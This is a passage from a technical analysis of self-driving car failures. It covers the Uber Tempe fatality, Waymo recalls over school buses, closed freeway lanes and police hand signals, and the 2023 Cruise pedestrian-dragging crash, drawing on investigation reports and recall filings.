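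After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. It used the car's recorded speed and position, with 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. If the driver did nothing, the system would have warned her 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car avoided the pedestrian because slowing gave her time to walk past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

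Volvo's City Safety system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore came from the fact that Uber's software delayed braking for an imminent collision, when Volvo's system would have braked immediately.

However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors. It counted the woman as detected once she was fully within radar range and the camera's view, 50 metres ahead, and did not account for the difficulty of recognising her in the dark. According to the NTSB, City Safety could prevent or reduce collisions with pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when braking would have begun.

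Physical tests offer some support. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, sent the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. City Safety would probably have reduced the impact, but the estimate of 17 out of 20 is for sensors that work perfectly.

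### The operator and Uber's safety management

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including a continuous 26.5 seconds during the first lap on the same section of road as the crash. She last looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before the impact.

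An attentive driver would probably have prevented the collision. Four days after it, police drove the car slowly towards an officer of similar height to the victim and in similar clothes, who stood by the median with a bicycle. The driver could see the officer when the car was still 637 feet from the crash site. A driver at normal speed who was not expecting anyone might have taken longer to notice her, and at first the car was coming out of a curve under a bridge. The NTSB therefore also considered the car's position 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the road ahead was straight. It calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. This estimate appears cautious, since the car would still have been about two seconds from the victim and needed only 21 metres to stop.

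Uber's software relied mainly on the operator in an emergency, but it alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. She had already completed the loop 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the difficulty of watching a machine that rarely fails. It had found the same problem in the Tesla crashes.

Uber had also weakened the supervision of its cars. Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Inward-facing cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them, so it knew distraction was a problem. It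 had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also named Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, which may have resulted from the methamphetamine in her blood.

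These findings explain why nobody corrected the software's errors, but the software would have mislabelled the woman in the same way with an attentive operator at the wheel. The NTSB accepted that developmental systems make such errors, and criticised Uber for testing one on public roads without enough safeguards to catch them.

### Uber's changes to the software

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It had planned some changes before the crash, and by then it had altered every part of the design that failed in Tempe:

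- The software kept an object's past positions when its class changed and used them to predict its path.
- It could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and would brake to reduce the severity of a collision that it could not prevent.
- It raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking remained on while Uber's system was driving.

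Uber changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on rules for prioritising brake commands so that Volvo's braking could stay on. This suggests the incompatibility had been an engineering problem the companies could solve.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross. The car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her. This is evidence that Uber fixed the known fault, but its engineers already knew what the software had to recognise, so the test is weaker evidence of how it would handle a person pushing a wheelchair or a shopping cart.

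Uber also told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. That finding came from driving on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, Uber's only public test route at the time, after the company had cut the maximum speed in its domain from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph the car needs only about a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 45 mph, so fewer situations require hard braking. Whether the software could work without suppression at 45 mph remained untested.

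Uber had put two people back in each car, with a camera system that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It had also created a separate safety department. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety assessment from every developer testing on public roads, and asked NHTSA to evaluate the assessments. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had sent one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

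### Two Waymo taxis and one towed pickup

Software can also recognise a vehicle but misjudge where it will go. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi in Phoenix, Arizona, came up behind a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where the taxi was travelling. The taxi's front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup.

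According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), neither taxi was carrying passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. Both taxis were moving in the same direction as the pickup at a similar speed, which limited the force of the impacts.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) traces the error to the pickup's unusual motion. The wheels on its rearmost axle were turned, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck and did not follow in the truck's path. The software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle", but Waymo does not report any problem with detecting the pickup.

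It also does not give the path the software predicted, but such an error could happen if the software assumed that the towed pickup would move roughly in line with its own body, as an ordinary vehicle does. An ordinary vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second with its body pointing 20 degrees away from the lane moves sideways at about 3.4 metres per second and can leave the lane in about a second. Software that applied this pattern to the pickup would predict that the lane was about to clear, but the pickup stayed at the same angle and continued straight ahead.

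In Tempe, too, the software predicted motion from how objects in a class usually move, and the object moved differently. A longer tracking history could correct such a prediction if the software gave it enough weight. The pickup's past positions would have shown it continuing along the road at an angle, and the woman's would have shown her walking across the road. Waymo does not say how its software weighed the pickup's history, so the comparison is tentative.

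Waymo began installing a software fix on 20 December 2023. All 444 affected vehicles had it by 12 January 2024, a month before Waymo filed the recall (NHTSA, 2024), so the recall served mainly to put the defect on the public record.

As in Tempe, the vehicles were probably inside their operating domain. Waymo's taxis were operating driverless as usual in Phoenix, and the company identified no breach of a declared condition, but the recall report does not describe the domain. Uber had trained its operators to expect people crossing mid-block, whereas nothing in Waymo's account suggests that its designers had considered a vehicle being towed like this. Waymo called the combination "exceptionally rare". It had an interest in describing the event narrowly, since tow trucks are common and any competent driver expects to meet one. But the details it stressed, the pickup's persistent angle and its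 failure to follow the truck, did make the pickup's motion hard to predict, so on the available evidence this was an in-domain novelty.

The second collision does not change that answer, because it happened only minutes after the first, before Waymo had time to analyse what went wrong. It also does not show that such pickups are more common than Waymo claimed, because both taxis hit the same pickup and their software had the same weakness.

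## School buses, closed lanes and police directions

An automated vehicle can detect, classify and track everything around it and still drive where it must not, because some objects change where vehicles may go. Traffic must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, cones close a lane, and a police officer's raised hand overrides a green light. Waymo's driverless taxis responded incorrectly to all three between September 2025 and November 2026, and the company filed four recalls over these errors.

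### What the software has to infer

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm, which swings out from the driver's side while children get on or off. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. Other traffic must stop and wait until the driver switches off the lights and folds the stop sign away.

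Recognising a school bus is easier than responding to it correctly. The software also has to tell whether the bus's signals are on, and a single camera frame can capture a flashing lamp between flashes. It has to work out whether the requirement to stop applies to its own lane, since many states exempt oncoming traffic on a divided road. It then has to follow that requirement for as long as it applies and keep other rules from overriding it.

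If the cones closing a lane stand 20 metres apart, a car two metres wide fits easily between them, and at 65 mph it passes each gap in 0.7 seconds. Lidar correctly measures the gaps as open road. The cones close the lane only by convention, so the software has to infer the closure from their pattern. When a police officer directs traffic, the software has to work out which line of traffic a gesture applies to, and the order stays in force after the officer turns away.

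A stored map helps the software find fixed signs and traffic lights because it records their locations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of questions to Waymo, also counts the signs and signals on a school bus as traffic control devices, but these move with the bus, so a map cannot record where they will be. The map shows lanes closed for roadworks as open unless staff add the closures. They can do this when a road authority announces a closure in advance, but the map will still be wrong if crews start late, move their cones or finish early.

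### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi with no safety operator approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta, Georgia. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, past the crossing control arm and close to children who were getting off. It continued along the other side of the bus, past the stop arm.

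A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus violations, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In a letter quoted by NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the Austin district wrote that one taxi drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

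The district asked Waymo to stop operating when students usually travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused, saying its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### The wrong rule took precedence

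Waymo filed its recall on 10 December 2025, covering 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to a change in how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do, which has little to do with recognising buses. The change came in a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. After the release, a car that was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

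The car had therefore recognised the bus and begun to respond correctly. The error arose in prediction, and motion planning then gave the rule against obstructing buses priority over the rule about stopping for them. The Atlanta taxi's behaviour fits this account, though the filing does not name that incident.

Waymo says the features for priority vehicles existed earlier without causing this behaviour. If so, an update to one part of the software created a failure in another while the declared domain stayed the same. Good test results around school buses in July would have been weak evidence of how the cars on the road in late September would behave around them.

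Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. Austin alone counted more than 12 violations, either because some did not lead to a citation or because some had other causes.

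### Violations after the fix

The Robot Report writes that five of Austin's 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured the school district that it had updated the software. Installation took almost two weeks, so some of those cars may still have had the old version. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, the district knew of a 20th incident by 5 December, and a spokesperson said that this citation also came after Waymo had declared the problem fixed.

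NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a later incident that had a different cause. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out.

An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended.

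This time the failure was in recognising the bus's signals, and a remote worker made the final error. The December recall could not have prevented it, because that update changed how the car responded to a bus whose signals it had already recognised. The taxi was safe where it was, and waiting for the bus to leave would have delayed it only briefly. Passing could have killed a child, so even a modest probability that the signals were on was reason enough to stay. One mistaken answer from the remote worker should not have been enough to make the taxi move.

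Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the taxi did. Human drivers break this rule too, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. But unlike one driver's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software can appear in every car that runs the same version.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and why violations had continued. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025 and that the total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

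Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was longer. If there were ten violations in those two months and 15 in the next six months of school, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. The later count would also rise if the fleet drove more miles.

Waymo's reply is weak for two other reasons. A taxi receives a citation only if someone records the violation and pursues it, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would help. NHTSA had asked Waymo in December 2025 how many such encounters each of its vehicles had had.

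### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes, 13 times in April and May 2026 and 11 times that autumn. The table's dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted. The autumn counts come from Waymo's second filing, 26E086, as reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

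| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One taxi drives past a ramp closure sign into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
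| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more taxis enter closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating scope |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 18 November | Waymo stops using freeways throughout the United States |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

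According to the June filing, the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past" ramp-closure signs. The roadworks were planned in advance, so a current list of closures could have kept the cars away even if their cameras misread every sign.

In the Bay Area, the cones stood beside the taxis' lane. Waymo said the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the taxi "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, which suggests that it was dealing with several demands at once.

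The two causes are hard to separate because both can lead to the same manoeuvre. The rule for braking on uncertain evidence has a counterpart here. If *p* is now the probability that the next lane is closed, the car should stay out of it when

***p* × cost of entering a closed lane > cost of staying in the present lane**

As an illustration with invented numbers, a planner might assign a penalty of 100 to entering a closed lane and 60 to staying in its current lane while another car merges too close. If the software assigns a 100% probability to the closure, the car stays in its lane because 60 is the lower penalty. If it assigns a 50% probability, the expected penalty for entering falls to 50, and the car drives between the cones. The car would also enter at 100% probability if its designers had set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 50. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs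 such risks.

The remedy addressed both causes. Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one, which reduces the danger to workers even when the detection is uncertain. Waymo also improved its procedures for planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

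### The return to closed lanes and the California ban

The problem continued after the June remedy, with 11 events in the autumn. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them, but road crews rely on cones to keep fast traffic away from people on foot.

The last three entries, on 9 November, came after Waymo had narrowed its operating scope. They are probably the ones in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, described by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three taxis entered restricted construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions.

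According to Rivers, another taxi tried to overtake a rolling roadblock a day later. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that in this manoeuvre, also called a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This gives crews ahead time to clear debris or a crash. The taxi drove briefly on to the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

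No sign or cone marks a rolling roadblock, so the software has to infer from how the patrol cars move that it must not pass them. It may have detected the cars correctly and planned a way around them, as it would for any slow vehicle. Waymo's public statements do not establish whether recognition or planning failed.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways that week. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The June recall covered only its fifth-generation driving system, but the second recall also covers the sixth. At the end of November the company was still working on a remedy, and its cars remained off freeways.

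### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed another recall, 26E087, on 19 November over how its taxis respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026. An officer at a junction signalled a Waymo taxi to stop, and the taxi halted at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the taxi rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which draws on the filing.

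The taxi initially detected the officer, interpreted the gesture correctly and followed it, but it apparently treated the order as valid only while it could see the officer. Uber's software in Tempe similarly stopped using information it needed when it discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time her label changed.

The officer's order also made up for the taxi's limited view. A person standing in the junction can see vehicles hidden from a driver at the stop line, such as the one behind the obstruction. The taxi relied on its own sensors instead of the order, and they could not detect that vehicle.

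Waymo began installing a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The collision happened four months before the first cars received the fix.

### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

A developer that cannot yet fix a weakness can keep its vehicles away from the places or times where the weakness matters. Waymo did this with freeways. It had earlier done the same in its flood recall, adding weather constraints as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA.

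Such a limit works when the hazard coincides with a condition that the vehicle can check beforehand. Route-planning software can exclude freeways, for example. School buses also pick up and drop off students mostly at known times, so the limit that Austin requested would have prevented most of these violations, including the one at 7:55 am in January.

Waymo had an argument against the request besides its confidence in the fix. It says its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR notes that independent analyses support the claim that they are safer. If passengers switched to human drivers for several hours a day, the change might prevent violations but lead to some crashes. But those figures cover driving in general and are weak evidence of how the cars behave around school buses. Violations also continued after November 2025,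 which undercuts the reason Waymo gave at the time. The more cautious choice would have been to halt service during school runs until the company could show a low rate of violations per bus encountered.

The freeway limits Waymo set in April and on 6 November were too narrow. The April measures dealt with ramps and planned closures, and a month later taxis in another state drove between cones. The November limits probably left open the freeways where the three entries occurred on 9 November, since Waymo controls where its cars may go. If Waymo had excluded those roads three days earlier, the entries would have been domain violations.

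Leaving freeways also does not make the software better at recognising closed lanes. Crews put out cones on city streets too, where Waymo's cars continued to operate, although mistakes there are less dangerous because speeds are lower. No practical limit on where the cars drive would keep them away from officers directing traffic, since police can take over any junction when its lights fail or a crash blocks it. Waymo therefore had to change the software.

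### Common hazards inside the domain

School buses and roadworks are not rare, and Waymo had prepared for both. Its cars had special rules for school buses, its remote staff received a question written for exactly the situation on East Oltorf Street, and the roadworks in Phoenix were scheduled.

Waymo says the closed-lane events arose from unusual circumstances, and some details of these cases were less common. The Atlanta taxi, for example, approached the bus from the side without a stop arm. That would matter if the taxi had failed to notice that the bus was loading or unloading, but it had stopped. The blocked view of the officer was not unusual, because when an officer stops one road to let traffic cross on the other, the crossing traffic often passes between the officer and the first car in the queue.

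The vehicles were probably within their declared operating domains in all of these cases. NHTSA asked Waymo whether each school bus incident happened within its operating domain, and the recall filing mentions no unmet condition. The January incident happened in daylight and clear weather on a dry city street. The domain also included freeways. Waymo reported to NHTSA that a taxi was within its domain during a California freeway crash in May 2026, and gave the same answer for a crash on an Arizona freeway, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026).

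Driving into a closed lane is a failure inside the domain, even if the lane itself is outside it. No ordinary traffic may use a closed lane, and Thorn and colleagues list a closed road among the conditions a developer can exclude, so each taxi arguably left its domain when it passed the cones or the ramp sign. But it made the error beforehand, on a road that was open to it, and staying out of closed lanes is part of driving there. The failures with buses, cones and the officer were therefore known cases that Waymo's system handled badly.

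The rolling roadblock is harder to classify. Hogan had never heard of one before moving to California and found his first confusing, so a competent driver from elsewhere might not expect it. He still slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. California's police use the manoeuvre often enough that a developer operating on the state's freeways should have planned for it, so this is a known case too. Waymo has not said whether its designers had considered it.

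## Misreading a collision: the 2023 Cruise pedestrian dragging

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then almost immediately set off again, dragging her about 20 feet. Perception failed before the collision, as in the crashes described so far, but it also failed afterwards, when the software had to work out where the taxi had been hit and whether it could safely move.

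Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the taxi's data and video. Cruise (2024) released both reports in one filing to California's utilities commission, with much of Exponent's technical detail blacked out. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre at Stanford University, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and judges the taxi's driving more harshly. He based his account of the crash on what Cruise had released.

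### Before the impact

At about 9:29 pm the taxi and the Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, which becomes 5th Street after it crosses Market Street. The taxi was in the right-hand lane. Its lidar had detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the taxi hit her, and the software had correctly classified and tracked her as she crossed Market Street and waited at the corner. After the cars' light turned green, she stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

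| Time relative to the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 s before | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk and starts across the taxi's lane |
| 5.3 s before | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| 4.7 s before | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| 2.9 s before | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 1.2 s before | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
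| 0.78 s before | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, when the taxi is 21.5 feet short of the point of impact |
| 0.25 s before | 19.1 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi's front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 s after | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s after | 0 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s after | – | The taxi sets off again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
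| 5.8 s after | – | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 s after | 0 | The taxi comes to rest |

Until the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi's software detected, classified and tracked her accurately. It also predicted correctly that she would leave the taxi's lane before the taxi arrived. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked each path only against the taxi's planned path, and did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might hit each other. The taxi moved slightly to the right within its lane and kept accelerating.

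The software then began to lose track of the pedestrian during the 1.7 seconds or so she spent on the Nissan's hood and roof. By the time she lay in the taxi's lane, it was registering an unknown object and some occupied space ahead. This triggered braking, but only a quarter of a second before the impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the taxi "braked aggressively", but most of the braking came after the impact, and the taxi had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

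### Whether the taxi could have stopped

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She had just landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. It requested braking about half a second later.

Exponent also says that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment at which braking would have prevented the collision, which is ample time for software to react. When the Nissan hit her, the taxi was roughly 23 metres from the point where it would hit her. At 17.6 mph it could have stopped in less than 7 metres.

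The comparison with a human driver is more favourable to Cruise. Exponent estimates that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking to a stop would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. On these figures, a driver would have had to respond to the Nissan's impact within about 2.3 seconds to avoid hitting her. Glare or the pillar beside the windscreen might have kept some drivers from noticing the impact at all.

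Koopman argues that the taxi should have acted earlier. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted with high confidence that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but the taxi would have had less time to react if she had stumbled or turned back. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires, and Koopman thinks the taxi may have broken this rule. Cruise could reply that slowing was unnecessary because she had cleared the lane well before the taxi reached the crosswalk.

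That reply leaves out what happened next. When she stopped, oncoming traffic was blocking her way and the Nissan was heading straight for her. As Koopman points out, she might have seen it and run back across the taxi's lane. A careful driver would have had reason to slow down, even without foreseeing that the Nissan would throw her into that lane.

The taxi might have avoided hitting her if it had simply held its speed at 15 mph from the moment she stopped. When she landed in its lane, it would have been about 10 metres from the point of impact instead of 6.5. After the same half-second delay before braking, it would have had nearly 7 metres left and needed no more than about 5.5 to stop. This estimate is rough, and the margin is only a metre or so. It assumes that the taxi braked fully and that the Nissan threw her to the same spot.

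Exponent partly agrees with Koopman, since it lists the software's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might re-enter the taxi's lane as a contributing factor. They differ more on what standard to apply. Koopman objects that Exponent accepts the acceleration towards the crosswalk because the software could predict her movements accurately, but excuses the late braking because a human could not have reacted in time. If a developer relies on a computer's precision to justify driving faster near a pedestrian, it is reasonable to expect a computer's reaction time too.

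### How the software judged the impact

After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the taxi where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on what the taxi had hit, where on the taxi the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the taxi should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

When judging a collision, the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or other large object as a person, so it did not need to recognise a pedestrian to make the right choice. Exponent therefore rules out the intermittent classification as a cause of the second movement. In the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, changes of label repeatedly caused the software to lose the pedestrian's past positions.

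The software detected the impact but got its location wrong. To determine which side of the taxi had been hit, it used the positions where its tracker had last placed nearby objects. It probably relied on tracks partly because a pedestrian is so light. If a 1,700 kg car hits a 65 kg person at 18.6 mph, the impact slows the car by only about 0.7 mph, which is hard to detect while the car is already braking.

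The tracks were least reliable just before the impact because the taxi's body hid most of the woman from its lidar. For example, if a lidar unit is 2 metres above the ground and 2 metres behind the front edge of a bonnet that is 1 metre high, the bonnet blocks its view of the first 2 metres of road in front of the car. At 18.6 mph, the car covers that distance in about a quarter of a second.

Only one of the pedestrian's legs was in view of the lidar units used for collision detection. The leg was raised and bent out towards the next lane, which may be why the software placed her beside the taxi. The software classified the collision as a side impact and selected a pullover instead of an emergency stop.

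Koopman says the taxi acted as if it had forgotten the pedestrian. The software had tracked her for more than half a minute, until the Nissan hit her a few feet from the taxi. A person who lost sight of her then would assume she was still nearby, but Cruise's software did not use its earlier tracking to infer this. Waymo's software made a similar mistake when crossing traffic hid a police officer and the taxi stopped obeying his signal.

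Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In ISO 21448 terms, the weakness was a functional insufficiency, exposed by a person lying close to the bumper.

### What the sensors still showed

The taxi's wide-angle left camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The failure at this stage was therefore in detection and tracking.

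Other systems registered her indirectly. The anti-lock brakes activated when the front wheel ran over her. Two seconds after the taxi set off again, its traction control activated because her body was resisting its movement. The left rear wheel then turned at a different speed from the others, and the growing difference put the taxi into what Cruise called a degraded state, meaning that it had detected a fault in itself. It was programmed to stop in that state.

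The dragging therefore ended because the software inferred a fault in the taxi, without recognising that someone was underneath. According to Quinn Emanuel, the taxi could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to stop. The stop took about three seconds, although Exponent calls it immediate. Koopman notes that Cruise's definition of the relevant state describes the taxi as slowing gradually.

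None of these signals proves on its own that a person is under a car. Anti-lock brakes also activate on slippery roads, and wheels turn at different speeds on ice. But the taxi had detected the Nissan hitting a pedestrian and had then just collided with something its software treated as a person. Given all this evidence, the software should have rated it very likely that she was under or right beside the taxi.

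Cruise's remote staff, in Arizona, connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. In an internal interview after the crash, one of them described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps. Koopman infers she was at least partly on the taxi's hood before it ran over her. Exponent, which studied the video frame by frame, says she had already landed face down in the road. The remote worker may have been describing the Nissan, whose hood she had gone over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the remote staff to check.

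### Why the taxi pulled over

Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, because another vehicle may hit a car stopped in a live lane. Cruise designed the manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition (a safe stopped state) away from traffic. Koopman suggests that the company also had a commercial reason to keep its cars moving. Its stranded taxis had blocked streets and emergency crews in San Francisco, drawing heavy criticism.

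The side-impact response required the taxi to stop in the outermost lane. It was already there, with only a bicycle lane between it and the kerb, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a valid stopping place. The taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

Two errors combined to produce the second movement. The software would have chosen an emergency stop, whatever the map showed, if it had recognised a frontal impact. With a correct map, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was even though the software misread the impact. Cruise says in its summary of the findings that the map error was not a leading cause. That is fair as an account of why the software chose to pull over, but it understates how much the error mattered on this street. A correct map would not have helped if the taxi had been in the left lane,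 though, because the software would still have moved it right.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a vehicle locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. He also thinks it should wait briefly for remote staff. Here, waiting might have blocked one lane for a few minutes, whereas moving with the pedestrian underneath was likely to make her injuries much worse, so even a small probability that she was there justified waiting.

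Human oversight would not have guaranteed the right decision. The remote staff initially classed the crash as a minor collision, and a Waymo agent in Austin later told a taxi that a school bus's active signals were off. The safer design is for the vehicle to stay stopped after hitting anything that may be a person until someone has confirmed that the space around and under it is clear. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

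### The recall and the suspended permit

On 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should ground its fleet until they had improved how the vehicles detected pedestrians underneath them or outside the area close to them. According to Quinn Emanuel, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and another executive decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, and the company kept its driverless taxis running elsewhere until 26 October.

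Cruise filed a recall on 2 November, covering 950 units of its driving software. The software could make the taxi pull over when it should have stayed still, for example after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise had spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

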